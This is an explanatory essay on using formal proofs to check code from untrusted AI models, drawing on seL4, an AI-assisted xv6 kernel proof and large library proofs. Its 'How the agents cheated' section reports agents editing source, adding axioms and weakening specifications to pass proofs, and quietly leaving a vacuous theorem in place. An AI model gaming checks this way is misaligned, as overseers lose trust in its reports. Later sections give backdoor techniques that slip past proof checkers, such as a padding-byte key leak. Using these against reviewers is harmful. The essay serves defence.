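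The specification above would not rule out the backdoor that someone tried to plant in Linux's wait4 call, because it covers only the return value and the backdoor worked through a side effect. A specification of the kind used for seL4 describes the kernel's whole state before and after each call. For wait4, it would require the caller's user number to stay the same, and the line `current->uid = 0` would break that requirement for every caller who was not already the administrator.

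### Three descriptions of one kernel

seL4 is a microkernel: it manages memory, threads, messages between programs and access rights, and leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that the kernel keeps and that no program can forge.

The project describes the kernel at three levels, all in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification defines what each system call does but not how. The 2009 version, for example, let the kernel schedule any thread that was ready to run. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures, so its scheduler searches queues of threads from the highest priority down. As Hashimoto and colleagues describe, programmers write this level in a subset of Haskell, and a tool translates it into Isabelle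 definitions. The third level is the C code, which does the same work with pointers and arrays.

The link between levels is refinement, which means that everything the lower level can do is something the upper level allows. To prove it, the team defined a relation *R* that holds between an abstract state *a* and a concrete state *c* when *c* is a correct representation of *a*. They then proved, for every operation:

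if *R*(*a*, *c*) holds and the lower level can move from *c* to *c′*, then the upper level can move from *a* to some *a′* for which *R*(*a′*, *c′*) holds.

The team proved that if the C code and the executable specification start in matching states, they still match after one operation, and therefore after any number of operations. It then proved the same for the executable and abstract specifications. Together, the two results show that every run of the C code has a matching run of the abstract specification. This rules out a secret branch in the C code, because its behavior would have no match in the abstract specification.

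Most of the effort goes into proving invariants, facts that must stay true from one kernel call to the next, such as that two objects never occupy the same memory. The proof for one system call may depend on dozens of invariants, and every other call has to preserve them all.

Isabelle's "sorry" command temporarily accepts a theorem without a proof. The team removed the last "sorry" from the seL4 proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. By then, testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof had revealed 144 more. Most were slips, such as typos and misreadings of the specification.

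The proof shows that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. As the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* points out, this also rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks. An author therefore can't disguise a backdoor in proved code as an ordinary memory bug.

### What it cost, and what people still have to read

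The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and the proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. Heiser (2026) gives 11 person-years in *seL4*, excluding the tools and libraries that the team could reuse. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

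Heiser also reports that the proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with ten times as much to specify would take about a hundred times the work. Splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* independent modules of equal size would ideally cut the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*. But the parts of a minimal kernel depend heavily on each other, and the modules' specifications would probably add up to more than *n*. This scaling is a large part of why the first proof of a practical kernel covered a microkernel and not something like Linux.

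A proof checker checks the 200,000 lines of proof, so no human has to read them. No one has to trust the executable specification either (about 13,000 lines in 2009), because an error in it would make one of the two refinement proofs fail. People do have to read the abstract specification, which had about 4,900 lines. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for code review, that would take about 25 hours, compared with 44 for the C code.

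So the saving in pages is modest, and formal logic is probably slower to read than C. The gain lies more in what the reader has to look for. The specification has no pointer tricks or optimisations to hide in, and a strange rule in it appears as a strange rule. (An author can still write a specification that permits a leak without looking strange.)

### Proving that programs stay apart

Code that matches its specification can still be insecure if the specification itself is insecure. The seL4 team therefore proved security theorems about the specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the C code.

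Under the integrity theorem, an object can change while a program is running only if the access policy gives that program the authority to cause the change. For example, if a mail program has no write access to the payroll program's memory, no sequence of system calls by the mail program can alter that memory.

Confidentiality is harder to express, because a leak doesn't change the leaked data. The usual approach is noninterference, which compares two hypothetical runs. The notation *s* ~*d* *t* means that states *s* and *t* look identical to program *d*, even though secrets elsewhere in the machine may differ. With some conditions about which program is running left out, the theorem is that if *s* ~*d* *t* and the kernel takes one step from each, then the resulting states also satisfy *s′* ~*d* *t′*. If this holds at every step, *d* can't distinguish the two runs, so it gets no information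 about the secrets.

Real systems need some information to flow. In slides on the 2013 proof, NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, shows a machine in which data from the internet may reach the work area only through a malware filter. The team proved a version of noninterference that permits this indirect flow but forbids a direct one. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C the kernel then had, running on a single processor core, and does not cover leaks through timing.

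The team had to remove choices that the specification left open before refinement could extend this theorem to the C code. Code that refines a specification can make such choices in any way, including one that depends on a secret.

The theorems also depend on how someone sets up the machine. If the policy gives the mail program access to the payroll data, the kernel will allow that access. On some configurations, a verified program can set up the access rights at boot from a written description, but people still have to check that description. Since seL4 has no files, a file server running on top of it decides who may open the payroll file. The kernel's proof guarantees that other programs can't bypass that server or tamper with it. If an untrusted model wrote the server, its permission check needs its own proof.

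### From C to the binary

The 2009 proof covered the C code and assumed a correct compiler. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed that assumption by checking the compiler's output. One tool translates the kernel's binary into logic, using a formal model of the processor's instructions. Another translates the C code into the same logic, using the earlier proof's model of C. Automatic solvers then try to show, one function at a time, that the two versions give the same results on all inputs.

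A backdoor that a subverted compiler inserted into a kernel function would make the match fail, just as a faulty optimisation would. The check also catches cases where the compiler and the proof interpret C differently, which is a real danger because the C standard is ambiguous in places. This last link is somewhat weaker than the others, though. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that two of the tools, the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than Isabelle.

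### What the proofs take for granted

After listing their assumptions, Klein and colleagues (2009) wrote, "We prove everything else." The seL4 Foundation's current list includes some code that the proofs don't cover and several assumptions about the hardware.

The proof skips about 340 lines of assembly on Arm, a similar amount on other processors, and about 1,200 lines that run while the machine starts up. According to *Which code is verified?*, a forum post by the developers, every C function in the kernel has a proof, has a stated assumption or is never called, and the proof fails if anything is missing. An author therefore can't quietly leave the function with the secret branch out of the proof.

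But the author could put a backdoor in the code that the proof doesn't cover. A few lines in the start-up code could give a chosen program an extra capability before the theorems begin to apply. Reading those 1,540 lines once would take about a day, so human review is feasible, and the developers say they have reviewed the code thoroughly. They also proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct against an executable specification.

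The proofs assume that the processor behaves as modelled and that the caches and the address-translation buffer don't affect what the kernel does. They cover how the kernel manages virtual memory for other programs, which keeps those programs out of each other's memory. For the kernel's own memory accesses, the developers worked out by hand which conditions had to hold and then proved those. They could have missed one, and the Foundation says of this part that "you have to trust us."

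Devices that write directly to memory are probably the most serious gap for anyone who wants a model to write drivers. A network card's driver is an ordinary program under seL4 and can't touch the kernel, but the card can. A hostile driver could tell the card to put the next packet on top of the kernel's own data. Hardware exists that confines each device to its own region of memory, but seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions takes it into account. Such drivers therefore need a proof as well. (Leaks through timing and physical faults in the hardware are also outside the proofs.)

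### Which machines the proofs cover

seL4 is verified only in particular builds for particular processors. The table combines the Foundation's list with later announcements from 2026. The "fast path" is an optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages.

| Build | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
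| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | No | No |
| Any processor, several cores | No | No | No |

The company Proofcraft completed the 64-bit Arm entry with a confidentiality proof, announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The status of the binary check on RISC-V is slightly uncertain. Heiser (2021) announced it in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, and Trustworthy Systems includes it in *The seL4 verification project*, but the Foundation's list gives binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite.

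seL4 has no proof for x86 processors with many cores, which most ordinary servers use. Coverage is incomplete even among smaller machines. Of the five RISC-V platforms in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025), only one had been verified by 2024.

### Where the bugs turned up

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009. The Foundation is reporting on its own product, but the code is public and has run in deployed systems for more than a decade. Over the same period, developers found defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover.

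The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) both describe security fixes for kernel crashes that occurred only in unverified configurations. One of these bugs had been in the kernel since version 4. The worst flaw reported in the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run arbitrary code inside the kernel, again only on an unverified x86 build.

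Two other flaws fixed in that release also affected verified builds. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had this bug. The proof didn't rule it out because it relied on the assumption that cache operations worked correctly. Heiser had written in March that verification means the kernel cannot crash, which is true only if the proof's assumptions hold.

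The second flaw was in the code that saves and restores registers when the processor switches between programs, which the proofs also assume is correct. On Arm chips in hypervisor mode, the kernel failed to save and restore one register, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains that data left in registers across such switches had required new proof techniques for 64-bit Arm. According to the same release notes, work on new proofs had exposed several of the other bugs fixed in that release.

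Studies of other verified software found much the same pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point. But after about six processor-years of testing, they had found no wrong-code bugs in the middle section of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. All the other compilers had such bugs in that section.

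The bugs they did find in CompCert were in code the proof didn't cover or in the proof's assumptions. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the C source. Others arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that didn't exist.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers must agree on shared data, and found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could report success when they should have failed.

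All these studies looked for accidental errors, so they can't show how well proved code resists sabotage. But a saboteur faces the same proof obligations as anyone else, and so would have good reason to target the connecting layers and the assumptions.

### Models as auditors and as provers

In autumn 2026 the seL4 Foundation released seL4 17.0.0 after an audit of the unverified configurations and of the code that the proofs skip in verified ones. It announced no defect in proved code, and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. The Foundation did not say whether a model had found them, but one probably did, since Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software and had reported 5,087 of them in 680 projects by 2 November. An audit can't rule out a backdoor in 1,540 lines as a proof could, but models can repeat it cheaply after every change.

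Models have also written proofs about seL4, so far mostly of theorems that people had already proved. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model on the steps of existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had held back. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result, by GPT-4, was 27.06%, though on a different set of 340 theorems. A proof counted only if Isabelle accepted it and it contained no "sorry" or similar placeholder.

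In one example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), language models could not prove a theorem about swapping two capabilities, even after several rounds of seeing Isabelle's error messages. The failed attempts used computing time but did not weaken the assurance, because Isabelle rejected every one of them. These results from early 2026 understate what models can now do. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents have since written most of a proof for an entire small kernel, xv6.

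## Can a model supply the proof along with the code?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream, mostly because of how proofs are checked. If a model makes up a step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so Kleppmann considered writing proofs one of the best uses of a language model. Kleppmann argued that people could then stop reading AI-generated code, just as they rarely read the machine code compilers produce.

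Kleppmann was thinking of mistakes, but the argument also applies to malice, because a checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The argument holds only if the model cannot change what it has to prove, whether by rewriting the statement, altering the code or adding assumptions. Models wrote several very large proofs in 2026, which test both the argument and this condition.

### A proof of a whole Unix kernel

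xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel that MIT wrote for teaching. It has processes, a file system and device drivers, and it runs on several processor cores at once, which no verified version of seL4 does. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT describe how they verified it with many Claude Code agents working in parallel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the logical framework from scratch.

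The main theorem restricts what the system may print on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, such as one for running out of memory. The theorem also covers the commands `cat`, `grep`, `sync` and `seccomp`, and several ways of combining commands. Files must survive a loss of power. If a user writes "again" to a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for "a", the word "again" must appear.

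This short statement rules out many faults. To print the right words, the kernel has to find the right program on the disk, load it into memory, run it alongside other processes and handle interrupts correctly. A mistake in any of these steps would allow the wrong output in at least one possible run, and the proof covers every run.

For other commands, the theorem guarantees less. A user can type `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the program that reads commands, and after that the theorem no longer restricts what appears on the console. But the user still can't corrupt the kernel. The researchers proved that, whatever instructions a program contains, after each processor cycle either the program is still confined to its own memory or the processor has jumped to the kernel's handler. The kernel is therefore safe from an application that an untrusted model wrote, even if nobody has examined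 the application.

### One function at a time

xv6's proof has to deal with eight cores and several devices that can act in any order. Going through the possible orders one by one would be hopeless, so the proof uses concurrent separation logic, in which every piece of memory has an owner.

When several cores share a counter, a core increases it by loading the value, adding one and storing the result. If a second core updates the counter between the load and the store, the first core will overwrite that update. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. In the proof, the lock owns the counter as long as no core holds the lock. A function that acquires the lock receives ownership of the counter and can treat it as if no other core existed, but must give ownership back when it releases the lock. A function that changed the counter without acquiring the lock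 couldn't be proved correct, because it would be writing to memory it didn't own.

This lets the agents work on one function at a time. A general theorem then combines the separate proofs into one statement about the whole machine, covering every order in which the cores and devices can act. Like seL4's executable specification, the specifications of individual functions are not part of the final statement, so people can read them less carefully.

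### Proving the bytes instead of the source

The theorem applies to the exact bytes of the kernel binary and the initial disk image, used on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer. RISC-V International, which maintains the processor standard, publishes the core of that model, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich added the memory and devices.

Proving the binary correct removes the compiler, assembler, linker and build settings from the TCB. If any of them mistranslated a line or inserted a backdoor, the proof would have to account for the resulting instructions. For seL4, extending the proof to the binary took a separate step after the proof of the C code.

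One small example shows what the proof has to deal with. When xv6 starts, it works out a process's position in a table by dividing a distance in memory by 360, the size of one entry. Division is slow, so the compiler GCC avoids it. Since 360 = 8 × 45, GCC shifts the number right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by

0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5, the inverse of 45 modulo 2⁶⁴.

Multiplying by this inverse gives the same answer as dividing by 45 whenever the division leaves no remainder, which is always true here. Someone reading the machine code could easily think the constant had been planted. The proof shows that the instructions compute the right position, so nobody has to judge whether the constant looks suspicious.

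The disadvantage is that the proof applies to only one binary. A small change to the source can shift addresses throughout the kernel and break proofs about functions that nobody edited. Few human experts would agree to repair the proofs after every compilation, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent did it within several hours each time. People still have to trust Rocq's proof checker and the machine model, and understand the theorem.

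### The bugs in xv6

The work found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program `grep`. It also found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates that model for the proof assistant Lean.

One kernel bug was a race between deleting a file and creating another. xv6 keeps a numbered record on disk for each file. When a process deleted a file, the kernel marked the record as free before it had finished using its copy in memory. In that gap, a second process could create a new file with the same record. If the second process then deleted its file, the record could stay marked as in use until the next restart, although no file was using it. In another bug, a request to kill process number 0 could mark an unused slot in the process table as killed, and the next process to get that slot would die as soon as it started.

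Universities have taught from xv6 for years, and the code is short enough to read in a few days. Yet ten bugs, none known to be deliberate, remained in the kernel, which suggests that reading alone can miss bugs even in short, widely studied code.

### What people still had to do

Galois, a formal methods company, published an earlier assessment called *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. It found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". The xv6 researchers did a lot of this managing, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, which is itself long.

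The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at finding the right abstractions. In the file system, for example, they described everything in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the work stalled. It resumed after the researchers made the agents introduce abstractions for file records, directories and directory trees. People also had to work out which function should own which piece of shared memory.

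Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to the goal. The researchers then discarded the work and restarted with a more precise goal, and three parts of the proof needed three attempts. Review by other agents could help. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed plan for the disk cache. Two more agents then reviewed the plan, and after about ten rounds of comments over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

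Even so, people did far less work than on earlier proofs. If both researchers had worked eight hours on each of the 102 days, they would have spent about 15 minutes per line of kernel code, compared with half a person-day for seL4 in 2009. The comparison is rough because the two theorems differ and the seL4 team had no earlier kernel proof of that kind to learn from.

### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

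The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A kernel that hung as soon as it started would satisfy it. Running xv6 in an emulator easily shows that it does respond, but only in ordinary use. A hostile author could make the kernel stop forever on receiving a secret input, and the theorem would still hold. Ruling that out requires a proof of liveness, meaning a proof that the system eventually does what it should.

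The theorem also doesn't establish noninterference, so a kernel that satisfies it could still let one process learn another's secrets. For example, the kernel could encode a secret in the numbers it assigns to new processes, if the specification doesn't determine those numbers. For a policy about who may read the payroll file, this gap is probably more serious than the lack of a liveness proof. seL4 has a noninterference proof on some processors.

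Most importantly for the question of an untrusted author, people wrote xv6 and did not design it for verification. The project shows that models can write a proof for a kernel they didn't write. It doesn't test the case where the same model also writes the kernel and has a reason to look for gaps in the theorem.

### How the agents cheated

The agents broke the rules of the task more than once, although nobody had asked them to subvert anything. In the clearest case, an agent had to verify the function that finds an unused file record on the disk. The proof required showing that no other process could interfere at a certain moment, which the agent couldn't do. In one attempt it removed the difficulty by changing the kernel's source code. In another it supplied the missing step by adding an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof.

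The researchers caught both. The agent had no permission to change the official copy of xv6, so its edit to the source could not reach that copy. The axiom appeared in a report, generated automatically with each build, that lists everything the main theorem assumes. The function did turn out to be unprovable, because of the race between deleting and creating files. If the axiom had stayed, the researchers would have had a finished "proof" of a kernel with a real bug.

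Early in the project, when each function's specification and proof were in the same file, agents also changed specifications to make the proofs easier, sometimes weakening them until they were useless. Putting specifications and proofs in separate files made it clearer to the agents which files they should not change.

The researchers found another problem only by chance. Near the end, they asked an agent to confirm that all the subprojects were complete so that it could archive their notes. The agent replied that one was incomplete, because its theorem about recovering from a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, which made the theorem empty. An agent had recorded this in the project's notes, but in a long list of technical details that the researchers had not read in full. This was hardly concealment, but the effect was similar. A proof checker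 can't catch such a problem, because the proof of the empty theorem was valid.

These incidents don't show how often models cheat at proofs. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured a related behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. The rate for newer models on proofs could be much higher or lower.

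A model can often pass a fixed set of tests by writing code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. This does not work against a theorem about all inputs, so to cheat, the model has to change the theorem, the code or the assumptions, and people can protect all three. They can keep the theorem and the model of the machine where the AI has no write access. A separate computer can then check the submitted proof, list its axioms, and compare the binary in the theorem with the one that people will install. The same checks apply whether the AI is hostile or is honest but cuts corners.

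### 123 libraries that don't crash

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published results on a much larger body of software in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

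All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. Developers supply OSS-Fuzz with small test programs that pass generated inputs to a library, and the researchers used 239 of these as entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. For each input, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check in the code that a condition holds, as it always should).

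A fuzzer looks for these failures but cannot try every input, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The proofs cover all of these inputs, but only for the code these entry points can reach.

But a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. The permission check with the secret number returns "true" for a particular tag and exits normally, so it would satisfy this property. A cryptographic library that accepted every forged signature could satisfy it too. The method could cover 123 libraries in large part because the absence of crashes is easy to state for any program. To rule out a backdoor, somebody has to write a separate description of what each library should do.

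The environment is also narrower than the headline suggests. The researchers compiled the libraries for RISC-V and linked them with musl, a small version of the standard C library. They acknowledge that most people run the same libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a larger version. A proof about one binary doesn't carry over to another, even if both come from the same source code.

The study is not entirely independent of the xv6 work, since Zeldovich is an author of both. People had written most of the software before the project began, so this study, like the xv6 work, mainly tests how well models write proofs.

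### Towards ordinary computers

A separate project aims to verify programs on the machines that most people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), from the security company Zellic, presents a Lean proof about a complete run of a 64-bit x86 Linux program, including the glibc code that runs before the program's own code. The work began only in mid-September and used frontier models with expert guidance.

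Moving to x86 and glibc makes even simple operations harder. The musl function for comparing two pieces of text uses 14 instructions with 4 jumps on RISC-V. The glibc version Zellic had to handle uses 316 instructions with 45 jumps, because its developers optimised it for speed on particular processors. Zellic's theorem also assumes the exact processor of its test machine and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program may still crash during start-up, although the theorem limits what it can do before then. Leip calls the release a research preview, and it is some way from covering the software on an ordinary server.

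The Signal Shot project is one effort to verify a major application from end to end (Gavran, 2026, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*).

### Proofs that nobody reads

The xv6 proof has about ten times as many lines per line of code as the original seL4 proof:

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
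| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| What the proof is about | C source | Binary |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 |
| Human effort | 20 person-years | 2 researchers with agents, 102 days |

Part of the difference comes from working with individual instructions and several cores, and part comes from proof style. Human experts save effort with commands that search for a proof automatically, but the searches slow down each recheck. The xv6 agents often wrote out every step instead, which makes the proof longer but faster to check. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of a proof's difficulty.

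At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read the xv6 proof. The proofs for the 123 libraries are longer still. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts them at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion. Reading even 180 million lines would take one person more than 400 years.

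Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a well-known case against proofs of program correctness in the 1970s. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, discussed it and used its ideas elsewhere. Nobody would do that for a long, tedious proof about a program, they said, so it would deserve little confidence. Gavran returns to the debate now that people understand less and less of the code AI agents write, which is a new reason to want verification.

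The old objection to long, ugly proofs is weaker than it looks when the proof comes from an untrusted model. If the checker works, such a proof establishes its theorem just as firmly as an elegant one. The proof also never runs on the protected machine, so a backdoor hidden in it couldn't affect the kernel. Human readers would be a poor defence against a proof written to mislead them. But accepting such proofs means relying more on the checker, because an author who knew of a soundness bug in it could hide the step that exploits the bug among a million others.

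When nobody reads a proof, people lose understanding. A mathematician who reads one often notices that the theorem is weaker than it sounded, or that an assumption is odd. A careful reader might have noticed early that the crash theorem in the xv6 project was empty. Without such a reader, people have to scrutinize the theorem and its definitions directly, and they can easily forget to do this because the work looks finished once the proof passes the check.

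### When one model writes everything

The easiest way to get code and a proof together is to ask one model for both, and programmers have started to do this. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of an existing software package and look for problems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but object that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, but the objection is sound. The model wrote both the formal description and the proof, and if the description doesn't match the program, a proof about the description guarantees nothing about the program.

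An honest model could make that mistake by accident, and a hostile one could leave the backdoor out of its description. The xv6 proof avoids this particular problem because its theorem is about the bytes of the binary, which a separate program can read in without the agents' help.

As Keles points out, people also mean many things when they call software "formally verified". The compression library lean-zip, for example, has proofs that cover compression and decompression. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of contents could still crash it, because the proofs did not cover the code that reads the header. A saboteur could put a backdoor in that code and still truthfully describe the library as verified.

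The amount of work is still a problem for a larger kernel. Ginux, the model-written Linux-compatible kernel, has about 139,000 lines, including tests. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, its proof would need about 33 million lines, fewer than Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. But if effort grows with the square of the size, as Heiser found for the specifications of earlier proofs, proving Ginux would take more than 400 times as much work as proving xv6. Agents can work in parallel, but the xv6 agents relied on two people to find the right abstractions, which may be harder to speed up.

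People who commission a kernel can reduce the proof effort by accepting the code only if it comes with a proof. This requirement favors a small kernel with a simple structure, because the model has to prove everything it writes. xv6 was written without any need to make a proof easier.

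## Can the backdoor hide in the specification?

Anyone who asks for a proof has to choose the statement to be proved, and then has to trust that statement instead of the code. A hostile author who can't get a secret branch past the proof checker can try to get people to accept a statement that permits the branch. The checker can't catch this, because it only checks that the proof is valid, and a useless theorem can have a valid proof.

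Checking the specification instead of the code is still usually better, since the specification is shorter and people can write it themselves. But they have to know how a specification can be wrong.

### Theorems that rule out nothing

Most theorems about programs have the form "if *A*, then *B*", where *A* lists the assumptions. In logic, such a statement is true whenever *A* is false, so a theorem whose assumptions can never hold is true whatever *B* is. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous.

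Suppose that the theorem about the permission check assumed both that every file has an owner and that the system log, which is a file, has no owner. No machine satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem holds for any code, including the version with the secret number. This contradiction is easy to spot in a single line, but in a kernel proof with hundreds of conditions spread over many files, two could contradict each other without anyone noticing. The empty crash theorem that an agent wrote for xv6 was a milder case, because its assumption was possible but not true of real disks.

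An easy way to check that the theorem isn't vacuous is to require the author to give one concrete state, such as the state of the machine just after it starts, and prove that it satisfies every assumption. The theorem may still not apply when it matters, because a hostile author could add an assumption that holds at start-up but fails when the first network packet arrives.

A statement can also be too weak. The original specification of the permission check was an equation:

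check(*u*, *f*, *t*) = permitted(*u*, *f*)

An author could propose this instead:

if permitted(*u*, *f*), then check(*u*, *f*, *t*) = true

The implication that everyone who should have access gets it looks much like the equation, but a function that always returns "true" satisfies it, because it places no limit on anyone else. The reverse implication, that everyone who gets access should have it, protects the files, but a function that refuses every request satisfies it. The equation is equivalent to the two implications together.

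### Definitions under the statement

A statement can look right but mean something else, because its meaning depends on how its terms are defined. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean define "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the statement that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

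That mistake is harmless in the end, because nobody can prove the false statement. A saboteur would want an error that makes the theorem easier to prove. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a good candidate. Lean has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. An empty set has no smallest member, but the function has to return something, so it returns 0. The paper uses this behavior to get Lean to accept a theorem about "the smallest *n*" with a certain property when no number has that property.

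The same default could open a file to everyone. Suppose each file has a set of clearance levels at which its owner allows people to read it, and the specification lets a user read the file if the user's level is at least the smallest in the set. This is correct for a file unless its owner has allowed nobody. In that case the set is empty, its "smallest" member is 0 by default, and every user may read the file.

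Automated checks don't catch such definitions. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven rely on misleading definitions or types and pass every automated check, including one by a second, separately written proof checker, so only someone who reads the definitions will see the trick.

### A padding byte that leaks a key

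A statement can also be harmless in itself and still allow a backdoor, if it leaves the code a choice. Suppose that a kernel lets a program ask about the next message in its mailbox and replies with this structure:

```
struct reply {
    uint8  status;
    uint8  padding;
    uint16 length;
};
```

The padding byte has no meaning. It is there because many processors handle a two-byte number best when it starts at an even address. C compilers routinely insert such bytes, and the C standard allows padding bytes to have any value.

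The specification requires three things of the reply to a request *m*:

- status = status_of(*m*)
- length = length_of(*m*)
- padding is any value from 0 to 255

This looks reasonable. No correct program uses the padding, and insisting on a particular value would rule out code that works perfectly well.

Somewhere else in memory, another process has a secret 32-byte key, which the kernel can read because it can read everything. The author writes this code:

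```
r.status  = status_of(m);
r.length  = length_of(m);
r.padding = key[calls % 32];
calls     = calls + 1;
```

To prove refinement, the author has to show that the reply is always one that the specification allows. The obligations for the status and the length are trivial. The one for the padding is

0 ≤ key[calls mod 32] ≤ 255

which is true because every byte lies in that range. The proof checker accepts the proof, and it is right to do so. Meanwhile, any program that asks about its mailbox 32 times gets the whole key.

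This backdoor has no trigger and operates visibly on every call, but a tester who compared each reply with the specification would find nothing wrong. The code could also disguise the key by first combining each key byte with a stream of random-looking numbers that only the attacker can reproduce. The padding would then look like noise to everyone else.

Such a leak would also be easy to explain as an accident. Linux developers have fixed many bugs in which the kernel copied a structure to a program without clearing the padding, which still contained whatever had been in that memory before.

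### Why refinement does not preserve secrecy

A secret leaks if changing it changes what an observer sees, so checking secrecy means comparing pairs of runs, whereas refinement is checked one run at a time.

For a key *k*, let *A*(*k*) be the set of padding values that the specification allows on a given call, and *C*(*k*) the set that the code can produce. In the example:

*A*(*k*) = {0, 1, …, 255} for every key

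*C*(*k*) = {*kᵢ*}, where *kᵢ* is the byte of the key that the code copies on this call

Refinement requires that *C*(*k*) ⊆ *A*(*k*), which is true. Secrecy requires that *C*(*k*) = *C*(*k′*) for any two keys *k* and *k′*, which is false if the keys differ in that byte. The specification itself does keep the key secret, because *A*(*k*) = *A*(*k′*). Somebody could therefore prove that the specification is secure and that the code refines it, and still have a kernel that leaks the key. Researchers have known about this problem, called the refinement paradox, since the 1980s.

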